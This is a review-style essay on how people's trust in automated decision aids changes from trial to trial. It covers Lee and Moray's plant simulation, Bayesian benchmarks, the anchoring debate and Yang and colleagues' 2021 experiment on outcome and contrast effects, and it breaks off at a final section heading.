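# Hindsight, outcome and contrast effects in how people adjust their trust in automated systems

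## How trust changes with experience, and what makes a judgement biased

People who work with an automated aid, a system that recommends an answer or carries out part of a task for them, adjust their trust in it as they watch it succeed and fail. Engineers and psychologists have tracked these changes since the early 1990s. Some have proposed that well-known errors of judgement distort them, above all hindsight bias, outcome bias and contrast effects, which psychologists first described in other settings. Judging that proposal requires knowing how trust ordinarily changes with experience and how a sensible person would respond to the same experience.

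In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) asked 50 licensed US pharmacists to check filled medicine bottles on a screen. In each trial, the pharmacist compared a picture of the prescribed pill with a picture of the bottle's contents, then accepted or rejected the bottle. An image-recognition system also identified the pill. Its answer was shown from the start in one block of 100 trials, and only when it conflicted with the pharmacist's choice in another. After each trial, the pharmacists learned whether they and the system had been right, then rated their trust in the system on a slider from 0 ("Not at all trust") to 100 ("Completely trust"). The system normally identifies 98.5% of pills correctly, but the researchers chose images that included more of its natural errors, so it got about 79% right and each pharmacist saw around 21 errors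 per block. A correct answer from the system raised trust by roughly two points on average, and an error lowered it by more.

The 79% is the system's reliability, or the share of cases it gets right, while the slider records trust. Most researchers in the field use the definition of trust in Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which describes it as a person's attitude that the aid will help them reach their goals when the result is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as changing an answer to match the aid's. Lee and See distinguish the two because trust is only one influence on behaviour. A pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, and an operator who is confident of doing the job by hand may leave a trusted controller switched off. Kim and colleagues analysed only trust, and did not examine whether pharmacists overruled the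 system more often just after their trust ratings dropped.

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the aid can do. A pharmacist who had used the 98.5% system at work and expected the same in the experiment would have trusted the 79% version too much; one who gave up on it after three early errors would probably have trusted it too little. Calibration is harder to measure than to define. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 studies that tried to improve calibration and concluded that the choice of measure often limits how the results can be interpreted. In the pharmacist experiment, someone who set the slider at 79 was not necessarily estimating that the system was right 79% of the time, because the labels at its ends described degrees of trust, not percentages.

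### One rating at the end, or one after every trial

Most experimenters have asked about trust once, in a questionnaire at the end of the session. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, call this the snapshot view. Researchers using it have identified more than two dozen influences on trust, including the user's age and culture and the aid's reliability. But a single questionnaire cannot distinguish someone who has been gaining trust from someone who has been losing it if both give the same final rating.

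An experimenter who measures trust only at the start and end of a study can wrongly conclude that it never changed. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports how much participants trusted a construction robot that delivered materials. Average trust was 65.3 before anyone had worked with the robot, rose to 76.5 after a successful delivery, fell to 57.0 after a failed one, and returned to 65.6 after the robot displayed a sad face and an apology.

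Frequent ratings make it possible to work with changes in trust directly. The usual measure is the trust adjustment, which Yang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues define in the same way:

Trust adjustment(i) = Trust(i) − Trust(i−1)

Here i is the trial number. A pharmacist who moves the slider from 70 to 55 after the twelfth trial has made an adjustment of −15. No rating comes before the first, so 100 ratings yield 99 adjustments.

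On this measure, someone already at 98 can rise by at most two points but fall by as many as 98. An adjustment of zero is also ambiguous, because the person may have learned nothing new or may not have bothered to move the slider. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) deals with this ambiguity by examining first whether a person's reported belief moves at all, and then how it moves when it does.

The timing of trust ratings also limits what they can show. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) points out that surveys at regular intervals cannot identify the event that changed someone's trust, and tests letting people give a rating whenever they like. Even a single trial with a decision aid can include several events: the person's first answer, the aid's advice, the person's final answer and feedback on who was right. The rating comes after all of them, so an experimenter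 who wants to know which event changed the rating has to compare trials that differ in only one respect.

### The simulated pasteurisation plant

Trial-by-trial measurement dates back to 1992, when John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater. Participants could set each of these to automatic or manual control. According to Yang and colleagues, each person completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. Faults appeared on trials 26 and 40, when a pump stopped responding accurately. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) describes the pump as failing for one trial on one day and for all trials on another, so the second fault apparently persisted from trial 40 onward.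 Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell steeply at each fault.

Lee and Moray then fitted an equation that predicts trust on one trial from trust on the trial before, the plant's output and the presence of a fault. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that Lee and Moray both reviewed, print it with its coefficients. Multiplied out, it reads:

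Trust(t) = 0.570 × Trust(t−1) + 0.062 × Output(t) − 0.013 × Output(t−1) − 0.740 × Fault(t) + 0.296 × Fault(t−1)

Trust ranges from 1 to 10, and output ranges from 0 to 100 as a percentage of the plant's maximum. Fault is a code from 1 to 4 for the size of the error, where 4 means a pump misses its setting by about 35%.

Suppose a fault of size 4 lasts for one trial and output holds steady. Under the equation, trust drops by almost 3 points at once. On the next trial it is still half a point below where it would have been, and on the one after that about 0.3. If the fault persists instead, trust is down by 3.0 points on the first trial, 3.5 on the second and 3.8 on the third, and it levels off about 4.1 points below its old value. In practice a faulty pump would usually cut output too, which would deepen the fall. The summary in Lee's (1992) dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators'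 adaptation to automation*, which grew out of this work, also describes the effects of both brief and lasting faults as spread over several trials. Lee and See describe trust as having inertia.

The equation goes back only one trial because, Raeth and Reising report, Moray told them that adding data from two or three trials back did not improve the fit. It still reflects a person's whole history in condensed form, because it includes the previous trust rating, which depends on earlier experience. Leaving out the older trials therefore does not imply that participants had forgotten them.

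The study has two limitations. First, its instructions asked participants to assess the plant's *performance* by its predictability and dependability, and by their faith and trust in it. Dekarske and colleagues suspect that this wording encouraged people to tie their ratings to performance and ignore outside causes. Second, trust and reliance affected each other. An operator who lost trust in a pump and took manual control could no longer watch the automatic controller at work, which Lee and See offer as one reason why trust did not recover fully when the pump did. By contrast, a pharmacist who ignores the pill-recognition system still learns after each trial whether it was right. Experiments with recommending aids therefore show more clearly how people respond to evidence, because participants keep receiving it whether or not they follow the advice.

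The plant experiments also provided early evidence that trust ratings are related to behaviour. In a follow-up experiment, Lee modelled how much people used the three automatic controllers. Operators' trust, their confidence in their own ability and their general preference for manual or automatic control together accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation. Much of trust's contribution came in combination with this confidence, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring reliance from a trust rating alone.

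### Two regularities

Later experiments have added many details, and two general findings recur. Trust on any trial depends heavily on trust just before it, and it settles down as people gain experience with the same aid. (Researchers usually list a third, that failures move trust more than successes, under the disputed name of negativity bias.)

Kim and colleagues found both patterns in the pharmacists they studied. Trust ratings on neighbouring trials were closely related, and the relation weakened as the trials got further apart. The adjustments also shrank with practice. Each success changed trust by 0.037 points less than the previous success, and each failure by 0.402 points less than the previous failure. At that rate, the adjustment after the last of the 21 failures in one block would be about eight points smaller than the adjustment after the first.

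Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, give the most explicit account of how trust settles with experience. In their model, a person has one total for good experiences and one for bad, and trust is the good total divided by the sum of both. Each success adds a fixed weight to the good total, and each failure adds a fixed weight to the bad total. The totals grow with experience, so each new success or failure changes trust less. For example, if both weights are 1, a failure lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.67 for someone with totals of 4 good and 1 bad, but only from 0.80 to 0.78 for someone with totals of 40 and 10.

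Guo and Yang tested the tally on 39 people who had each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones that flagged possible threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the tally's predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.072, compared with 0.101 for a simplified version of Lee and Moray's equation that used only the drones' successes and failures. Guo and Yang attribute much of the improvement to settling, because the older equation gives a failure on the ninetieth trial the same immediate effect as one on the fifth.

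People differed in ways the average doesn't show. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three groups. One followed the pattern just described. In the second, the "oscillators", trust kept swinging up and down until the end. The third, the "disbelievers", had little trust throughout, and four of the 39 people gave very low ratings almost every time. The evidence may also not be fully independent, because X. Jessie Yang of the University of Michigan is an author of the pharmacy study, the drone analysis and the 2021 experiment, and all three use similar measures.

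Dekarske and colleagues, at a different laboratory, found some support for the first regularity. They had 80 people search a hidden grid alongside a series of automated searchers, which reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the targets they had found. In the group where this percentage changed from trial to trial, a model with a memory for earlier trials predicted trust moderately better than one without. What people had just seen of one searcher seems to have affected their rating of the next, even though the two were separate searchers with different colours.

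### A bias needs a benchmark

These findings do not yet show anyone making a mistake, because calling a pattern a mistake requires a standard to compare it with. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman did the most to make such comparisons systematic. In their 1974 article, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, they argued that people judge uncertain matters with a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics. People judge how likely something is to belong to a category by how much it resembles the category's typical members (representativeness). They judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (availability). And they estimate a quantity by starting from an initial number and adjusting it (anchoring).

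Tversky and Kahneman thought these shortcuts saved effort and were usually effective, but they were interested in the errors that come with them. These errors are predictable because people who use the same shortcut tend to err in the same direction. They compared this to how people judge distance, which is partly by how sharp an object looks. This usually works, but people overestimate distances on a hazy day, when outlines blur, and underestimate them on a very clear one. *Judgment under Uncertainty* applies the same reasoning to judgements of probability.

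The error in this example can be identified because anyone can measure the distance with a tape. Without that benchmark, we could say that two impressions of the distance differ, but not that either is wrong. The heuristics-and-biases programme that grew out of the article uses probability theory as its benchmark for judgements of probability. For instance, people who judge by resemblance give too little weight to how common something is to begin with and to the size of the sample. Comparing their judgements with a calculation that includes both factors reveals these errors.

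The usual benchmark for learning from experience is Bayesian updating, a rule for revising a belief when evidence comes in. The new odds of one hypothesis against another are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true.

Suppose a pharmacist thinks a pill-recognition system is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or poor, meaning right 60% of the time. The system then makes an error. A good system errs on 10% of trials and a poor one on 40%, so the likelihood ratio is 10 to 40, or one quarter. The odds that the system is good fall from 1:1 to 1:4, and the probability falls from 50% to 20%. The pharmacist's best estimate of its reliability should therefore drop nine points after this one error, from 75% to 66%.

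If the pharmacist starts with a better opinion of the system, with odds of 9 to 1 that it is good, the same error lowers her estimate from 87% to 81%. The correct size of an adjustment therefore depends on what the person believed beforehand, and experimenters seldom know that in enough detail to say that a given drop was too large.

Both regularities could come from Bayesian updating, but each has another possible explanation. A Bayesian's trust depends on its previous level because that level reflects all the earlier evidence. Anchoring would produce the same correlation between neighbouring ratings if people started from the slider's last position and moved it too little. Guo and Yang's equally weighted tally is the correct Bayesian update for an aid whose reliability is unknown but constant, so a careful learner's trust would settle over time, but the ratings of a participant who had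 stopped paying attention would settle too.

The benchmark also depends on assumptions about whether the aid's reliability changes. If an aid can break down, as Lee and Moray's pump did, recent trials are better evidence of its present state than old ones, and a sensible learner should stay ready to adjust their trust. A strong reaction to the latest failure could therefore be an error with a stable aid but reasonable with an unstable one. Guo and Yang assume constant reliability, but participants in an experiment may not, particularly if nobody has told them it is constant.

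Calibration is a separate standard. Someone whose rating swings between 65 and 93 around an aid that is right 79% of the time is well calibrated on average but overreacts on nearly every trial. A person can also update smoothly and end up miscalibrated, which happens in Guo and Yang's tally when successes and failures have different weights. In one illustration, they give a failure a weight of 50 and a success a weight of 20. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, trust under those weights settles at about 0.62 rather than 0.80. Guo and Yang call people whose ratings follow their model "Bayesian decision makers", but the label describes the shape of the trust curve, so people who fit it can still be miscalibrated.

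Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing trials with each other. If an aid performs equally well on two trials but trust changes by different amounts, something other than the aid's performance must have affected trust. The difference is evidence of bias only if that other factor carries no information about how good the aid is. Yang and colleagues discuss three effects from research on judgement that might produce such differences. Outcome bias is judging the same decision as worse because it happened to turn out badly. A contrast effect shifts the judgement of one thing away from another seen just before or alongside it. Hindsight bias is seeing an event as more predictable after learning that it happened.

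## The argument for expecting the same biases

Psychologists found outcome bias, contrast effects and hindsight bias by studying how people judge surgeons, gamblers, job applicants and past events. Yang and colleagues expected outcome bias and contrast effects to influence trust in automated aids as well, largely because both had turned up in so many other kinds of judgement. They give their reasoning in a few lines. Written out in full, and extended to hindsight bias, it runs as follows:

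1. A trust rating is a judgement about the quality of a decision-maker.
2. People form this judgement from results they see under uncertainty.
3. Classic research shows that outcomes, comparisons and hindsight distort such judgements.
4. Nothing about automation removes the causes of these distortions.

Therefore, outcomes, comparisons and hindsight will distort trust adjustments too.

### Two pairs of patients

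Yang and colleagues illustrate their predictions with two invented medical scenarios. In one, Mark and Brian are medically identical, and both find blood in their stools. A clinical decision system rates their risk of colon cancer as very low and advises against a colonoscopy. Mark, a hypochondriac with full insurance, insists on one anyway. It reveals cancerous polyps, and removing them saves his life. Brian can't afford a colonoscopy and soon learns that he has colon cancer.

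The system made the same error about the same kind of patient, so the two cases are equally good evidence about its accuracy. The patients fared differently because of money and temperament. If people show outcome bias, their trust will still fall further after Brian's case, and correct advice will raise their trust more when the task ends well.

In the other scenario, Amy and Marina are medically identical patients with painful skin lesions. The system concludes that both have skin cancer, while a doctor diagnoses it only in Amy. An expert review then confirms that the system was right about both. A contrast effect would make trust in the system rise more after Marina's case, because its correct answer contrasts with the doctor's wrong one. By the same logic, an aid's error should reduce trust in it more when the person using it had the right answer.

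The scenarios don't specify whose trust is in question. A hospital manager with both men's files could see that the errors match, but Brian knows only his own case. Participants in trust experiments are more like Brian, because they rate the aid after each trial and never see two matched trials side by side.

Yang and colleagues also describe hindsight bias but give no scenario or prediction for it. Brian's cancer might look obvious once he had the diagnosis, which would make the system's error seem less excusable.

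### What "carrying over" could mean

If trust did fall further after cases like Brian's, the pattern in the classic finding would have carried over. That would leave open two stronger claims, that the pattern had the same psychological cause and that people were making the same error. Yang and colleagues make the claim about error when they conclude that people are "rational only to a certain extent" in adjusting their trust.

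People's trust ratings can look like outcome bias even when their reasoning is sound. Suppose a nurse uses an aid that recommends which patients can safely go home. She finds out whether each patient had to come back, but not whether the recommendation was right. The aid is right 80% of the time. Patients come back in 5% of cases when it was right and 30% when it was wrong. By Bayes' rule, a patient's return raises the probability that the aid was wrong from 20% to 60%, and a patient staying well lowers it to about 16%. The nurse should therefore trust the aid less after a bad outcome, even though her ratings would look like outcome bias. This explanation doesn't apply to Mark and Brian, because everyone knows the system was wrong about both.

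When the pattern is an error, it can also have more than one cause. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, give the example of a surgeon whose patient dies after a risky operation. Observers may decide that the death was foreseeable and blame the surgeon for going ahead, which is an effect of hindsight. Or they may condemn the decision simply because it ended badly, whether or not they think anyone could have foreseen the death. Blank and colleagues looked for both effects in an online survey of 282 people in Britain and Germany, about two weeks after the 2012 Olympics. People who thought the Games had gone better also thought better of the decision to award them to London. Their opinion of the decision was also separately, but more weakly, associated with how foreseeable they found a good result. The survey was correlational, so it cannot establish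 what caused these opinions, but it suggests that a single rating can reflect both influences.

The distinction matters in practice because the nurse needs to know whether each recommendation was right, whereas that information would not help someone who already has it and rates the aid lower out of anger.

### How well the premises hold

A trust rating is only partly a judgement about the quality of a decision-maker. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), which gave the bias its name, Baron and Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to people, told them the odds the decision-maker had known, and asked some of them to rate the quality of the thinking. Nothing that happened after the decision could have made that thinking better or worse. But a trust rating, on Lee and See's definition, concerns whether the aid will help in the future, and past results are evidence about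 that.

Baron and Hershey recognise this difference. They point out that drawing cards can teach someone what proportion of a deck is red, unless they already know the deck is an ordinary one. Outcomes can be informative in this way only within a sequence of similar decisions. A trust experiment is such a sequence, and an aid of unknown reliability is like the unfamiliar deck. Participants can learn about the aid's reliability by seeing whether it was right. In Mark and Brian's case, once that is known, whether the task ended well reveals nothing more about the aid's reliability.

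The best support for this premise comes from another of Baron and Hershey's measures. They asked some people how willing they would be to let the decision-maker decide for them. This question concerns future decisions, and the willingness it measures is close to trust. These ratings, too, were higher after good outcomes.

People's trust in an automated system rises after it succeeds and falls after it fails, which shows that they do base trust on results. They also use what others tell them, and Lee and See include reputation and gossip among the influences on trust. The uncertainty also differs from that faced by Baron and Hershey's participants, who knew the odds and saw outcomes decided by chance. Someone who gets feedback on an aid after every trial knows whether it was right but has to work out the odds of it being right.

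The strongest evidence that such judgements are distorted comes from studies of outcomes. Baron and Hershey told 20 students about a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician went ahead with it. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the average rating by 0.70 points. Students gave both versions the same rating almost half the time, partly because many remembered their earlier answer. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 participants, also found that outcomes affected the ratings.

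For contrast effects, Yang and colleagues cite a 1972 study of job interviews in which the two previous candidates accounted for up to 12% of the variance in a candidate's ratings. Hindsight bias fits the premise least well because it is a bias in judging how predictable an event was, not how good someone is. Baron and Hershey thought hindsight would probably also distort evaluations of decisions, but noted that nobody had yet shown this.

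The claim that nothing about automation removes the causes of these biases is the hardest to assess, because we would need to know what the causes are. Baron and Hershey suggest three possible causes of outcome bias. People may overextend the useful rule that bad results usually come from bad decisions. The outcome may draw attention to the arguments on one side, as a death in surgery draws attention to the risk of operating. Or people may treat luck as a personal trait, as if some decision-makers could sense what was coming.

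People probably apply the useful rule of judging by results to machines at least as readily as to other people, since most of us already judge tools that way. The explanation based on attention to arguments is less certain to carry over, because an aid that gives only an answer offers no reasoning to reconsider, although users might still think back to warning signs in the case itself. The idea that people see a machine as lucky seems a stretch, and Baron and Hershey did not test the luck explanation even for human decision makers.

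Lee and See offer some general support for the premise by reviewing evidence that people respond socially to technology. For example, dominant users tend to prefer software with messages like "You should definitely do this", while submissive users prefer "Perhaps you should do this". But Lee and See also discuss the difficulty of extending ideas about trust between people to machines, and a social response to a program's tone is quite different from outcome bias. The names of the biases don't help to identify their causes either. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017) quotes the complaint that labels such as "anchoring" and "availability" "say nothing about the processes underlying judgment".

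### Is following advice a form of anchoring?

Researchers have already disputed whether one bias label, anchoring, fits what people do with an aid. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue that people can start from an AI system's advice and adjust too little. They asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student and a statistical model's prediction. They told the workers that the model was 85% accurate, and first gave them 15 practice cases chosen so that it was. In the 36 test cases, the model's predictions were right only 58.3% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct ones. Workers disagreed with these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per case, and 67% when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that extra time reduces anchoring.

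Their paper does contain a benchmark, a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights:

Odds of a pass = (student evidence)^α × (model's prediction)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The first two terms are likelihood ratios. A Bayesian gives all three terms a weight of 1, and anchoring means β is greater than 1. But Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by how often workers agreed with the model, and agreement also depends on how accurate workers think the model is.

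Suppose a worker has no prior leaning and believes the model is right 85% of the time, whichever answer it gives. For her, its prediction favours that answer by 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. If her own reading of the student's record favours the opposite answer by 3 to 1, she should still follow the model. If she knew that the model was right only 58.3% of the time, its prediction would favour its answer by only 1.4 to 1, and she should overrule it. An analyst who wrongly assumed that she knew the true accuracy would estimate her β at about 5 and diagnose severe anchoring, even though she had weighed everything correctly.

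Collins (2025) makes essentially this objection in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, arguing that it was reasonable for the workers to rely on the model because they had been told it was good and had seen it do well. He also notes that disagreement can't be used to tell whether people start from the model's answer and adjust, or defer to it unless they see a clear reason not to, which are different psychological processes.

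A second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, with 479 people, raises the same problem. Workers who saw the model's predictions did worse than unaided workers when the model was wrong and better when it was right. The researchers took the worse performance as evidence that anchoring does harm, but overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% with or without the model. Collins points out that workers could have avoided the losses entirely only by ignoring the advice, and they would then have given up the gains as well.

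Collins thinks the more common problem is that people give good models too little weight. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This is weaker support than he suggests, because a team can also fall short when a capable person defers to a poor model. His objection also doesn't show that the workers weighed the advice correctly. Some may have given it more weight than their belief that the model was 85% accurate justified. To tell, we would need to know what each worker believed about the model and how strong their own evidence was. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue more generally for giving participants well-defined decision problems, so that researchers can measure how much performance they lost.

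The 2024 review *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* repeats almost word for word the statement by Rastogi and colleagues that AI-assisted decision-making tasks are "prone to" anchoring bias.

### The case for keeping the idea of bias

Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust*, are much more favourable to explanations based on bias. Their paper proposes a workshop at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction (HCI). They start from the fact that people still trust AI systems too much or too little, despite decades of work. Users have limited time, attention and memory, so they rely on mental shortcuts, which can make a system seem more or less trustworthy than it is. For example, an early impression of a system's performance may affect later judgements regardless of its actual accuracy.

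Pareek and colleagues regard biases as features of human cognition rather than flaws, and want designers to counteract the harmful ones and use the others. For that purpose, knowing the pattern alone is more useful than the criticism of anchoring might suggest, because a designer who can predict that trust will drop after a bad outcome can plan for the drop without knowing its cause. But whether to prevent the drop depends on whether the lower trust is closer to what the aid deserves.

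Persistent poor calibration is not strong evidence that biases are responsible. People also misjudge aids when they have too little information or the wrong information, as the workers who heard "85%" did. Pareek and colleagues count more than 180 documented biases, so almost any mistake can be matched to one after the fact.

They do acknowledge that HCI lacks a common standard for studying biases, a claim from an earlier review that two of them co-wrote. In that review, *How Do HCI Researchers Study Cognitive Biases?*, Boonprakong, Tag and colleagues (2025) examined 127 papers and found 92 separate biases, including 22 instances where a paper gave no clear definition. Only 18 of the papers proposed ways to detect or quantify a bias. Boonprakong and colleagues recommend that researchers name and define the bias they are studying, and they acknowledge that bias may not be the best explanation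 for some of the behaviour. Yang and colleagues follow this recommendation by defining outcome bias and the contrast effect, and they specify which kinds of trial should produce the larger change in trust.

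## The 2021 experiment on outcome and contrast effects

To test for outcome bias and contrast effects, Yang and colleagues needed a task that people working alone sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong, so they chose picture recognition. Their 75 participants, who were 23 years old on average, each looked at 150 pictures for two seconds per picture. Sixty of the pictures would appear again later, and the other 90 were included to increase the load on memory. Participants then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, to distract them so that the test wouldn't be too easy.

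The test had 40 trials. In each, participants saw one picture from the original set and a new one that resembled either that picture or another from the set. They had to pick the one they had seen before. A trial ran as follows:

1. The participant chose a picture from memory.
2. The participant rated their confidence in that choice, from "I'm completely guessing" to "I'm completely certain".
3. The screen displayed the aid's advice: "The image recognition algorithm suggests LEFT", or "RIGHT".
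4. The participant made a final choice, which could be the same as before.
5. The screen displayed whether the final choice was correct.
6. The participant rated their trust in the aid on a line running from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

Each participant had an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, which meant 12, 8 or 4 errors in 40 trials. Yang and colleagues told participants that the aid was imperfect but not how often it erred. The researchers went no lower than 70% because an earlier meta-analysis suggested that below that level, people may do better without an aid. Participants earned $10 plus a performance bonus of $1 to $5. Fifteen took part remotely because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They were slower, probably because of internet lag, but otherwise behaved much like the 60 in the laboratory.

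The feedback showed only whether the participant's own final answer was correct. Because there were just two pictures to choose from, participants could work out whether the aid had been right. For example, someone who rejected the advice and saw "CORRECT" could infer that the advice was wrong. But this takes a moment's thought, and participants in the laboratory spent only about 13 seconds on an average trial, including two choices and two ratings. The pharmacists studied by Kim and colleagues did not have to make this inference, because their feedback also covered the system's answer. The rating screen was also slightly confusing, because its heading, visible in Yang and colleagues' illustrations, was "Rate System Confidence", while the labels on the line were about trust.

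### Eight performance patterns

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so there are eight combinations. Yang and colleagues call these "performance patterns" and label them with three digits, using 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In pattern 011, for instance, the person first picks the wrong picture, the aid recommends the right one, and the person switches to it. The standard deviations (SD) in the table show how much the adjustments varied between participants.

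| Pattern | First answer | Advice | Final answer | What the person did | Participants | Mean trust adjustment (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Kept a wrong answer the aid agreed with | 68 | −4.2 (4.2) |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Dropped a wrong answer the aid agreed with | 1 | Excluded |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected good advice | 72 | +1.6 (1.7) |
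| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | Took good advice | 71 | +1.9 (1.3) |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Took bad advice | 63 | −5.0 (4.6) |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | Rejected bad advice | 63 | −3.7 (4.4) |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | Dropped a right answer the aid agreed with | 5 | Excluded |
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | Kept a right answer the aid agreed with | 73 | +1.2 (1.0) |

Yang and colleagues excluded patterns 001 and 110 because so few people showed them. Their rarity is unsurprising, since both require a person to abandon an answer that the aid has just confirmed.

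The researchers controlled how often the aid erred, but the patterns also depended on what participants chose, so the comparisons are less secure than if participants had been randomly assigned to patterns. For the same reason, Kim and colleagues treated comparisons in the pharmacist study as exploratory when they depended on participants' own answers.

It also reduced the amount of usable data. Each comparison includes only people who showed both patterns being compared. Someone with the 90% aid saw four errors, spread over three patterns, so their figure for one pattern might come from a single trial.

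Yang and colleagues found that neither the aid's reliability nor participants' general readiness to trust machines significantly affected the trust adjustments, so they combined the three groups. Participants with more reliable aids did end the session with more trust, which the researchers attribute to having experienced more successes and fewer failures.

### The tests

Trust rose in all three patterns with right advice and fell in all three with wrong advice. Wrong advice changed trust more than right advice did. When participants were wrong both before and after the advice, wrong advice lowered trust by 4.2 points, while right advice raised it by 1.6 (patterns 000 and 010, d = 0.66). When they were right both times, wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 points and right advice raised it by 1.2 (patterns 101 and 111, d = 0.62). The effect size d is the average difference between two patterns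 divided by the standard deviation of that difference across participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

To look for outcome bias, Yang and colleagues compared trials that began the same way but ended differently. In one comparison, the participant's first answer was right and the aid's advice was wrong. Trust fell by 5.0 points when participants took the bad advice and ended up wrong (pattern 100), but by only 3.7 when they rejected it and ended up right (pattern 101). The difference was statistically significant (t(52) = −2.63, p = .01, d = 0.36). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no true difference. If each participant's difference between the two patterns is taken and these differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.36 means that about 64% of participants lost more trust when they ended up wrong.

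The other comparison covered trials where the participant's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Trust rose by 1.9 points when participants took the advice and ended up right (pattern 011), and by 1.6 when they rejected it and ended up wrong (pattern 010). The difference was not significant (t(67) = −1.08, p = .29).

The non-significant result doesn't show that outcomes stop mattering when the aid is right. Based on the test statistic, the data are compatible with effects ranging from a slight one in the opposite direction to a d of about 0.37, as large as the effect found after wrong advice. Even an effect that large would probably be less than one point. Yang and colleagues also did not directly test whether the outcome mattered more after wrong advice than after right advice, and finding a significant effect only after wrong advice doesn't establish that it did.

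In both comparisons, the outcomes differed because participants took the aid's advice in one pattern and rejected it in the other, so the effect of the outcome is confounded with the effect of following the aid. The wording of the feedback may also have contributed. The aid was wrong in both patterns 100 and 101, but participants saw "WRONG" after pattern 100 and "CORRECT" after pattern 101. Participants who reacted to the word without working out whether the aid was right would lose more trust after "WRONG". They would then appear to forgive the aid's error in pattern 101 when they had not noticed it.

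To test the contrast effect, Yang and colleagues held the advice and the final answer constant and varied the first answer. When the advice and the final answer were both right, trust rose by 1.9 points if the participant's first answer had been wrong (pattern 011) and by 1.2 if it had been right (pattern 111). This difference was the clearest of the four results (t(69) = 4.40, p < .001, d = 0.53).

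When the advice and the final answer were both wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant had first been right (pattern 100) and by 4.2 if they had been wrong from the start (pattern 000). Yang and colleagues call this difference marginally significant, with t(57) = 1.83, p = .07 and d = 0.24. They had chosen their sample size assuming large effects. If the true effect is only 0.24, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time, so the result is weak evidence either way. As with the outcome comparisons, a second factor varies here, because participants who were first right had also disagreed with the aid's wrong advice.

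Running several tests makes a chance finding more likely. Yang and colleagues adjusted their significance threshold for this when they compared successes with failures, but they mention no such adjustment for the four tests of outcome and contrast. If they had divided the usual threshold of .05 by four, the p-value for the contrast effect after right advice would have been well below the new threshold, and the p-value for the outcome effect after wrong advice would have been just below it.

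The outcome and contrast effects are also small compared with the effect of whether the advice was right. Outcome and contrast account for differences of between 0.3 and 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. Changing the advice from right to wrong, with the person's first and final answers held constant, makes a difference of 4.9 or 5.8 points.

### "Rational only to a certain extent"

Yang and colleagues consider it rational that participants raised their trust after the aid succeeded and lowered it after the aid failed, but irrational that outcome and contrast influenced the size of these changes. They find the outcome effect "disconcerting" because the aid influences how a task ends but does not entirely determine it. They write that an error by the aid is "forgiven to some extent" if no harm follows.

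The results show that trust depended on more than whether the advice was right. But that is irrational only if the other influences carry no information about the aid, and the contrast effect may carry some. An aid that is right when the user is wrong has just been useful, and participants may reasonably consider that when asked how much they trust it.

Yang and colleagues also infer from the contrast results that people's trust in a machine is probably related to their confidence in themselves, because participants' trust adjustments varied with whether they could do the task alone, and confidence is strongly related to ability. Earlier researchers had treated trust and confidence as independent, and had found that people use automation when their trust exceeds their confidence.

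The inference is indirect, and a single right answer is a rough measure of ability when half of all guesses are right. Participants rated their confidence on every trial before seeing the advice. These ratings would have helped to separate the answers they knew from lucky guesses, but Yang and colleagues report no analysis of them.

### The self-serving explanation

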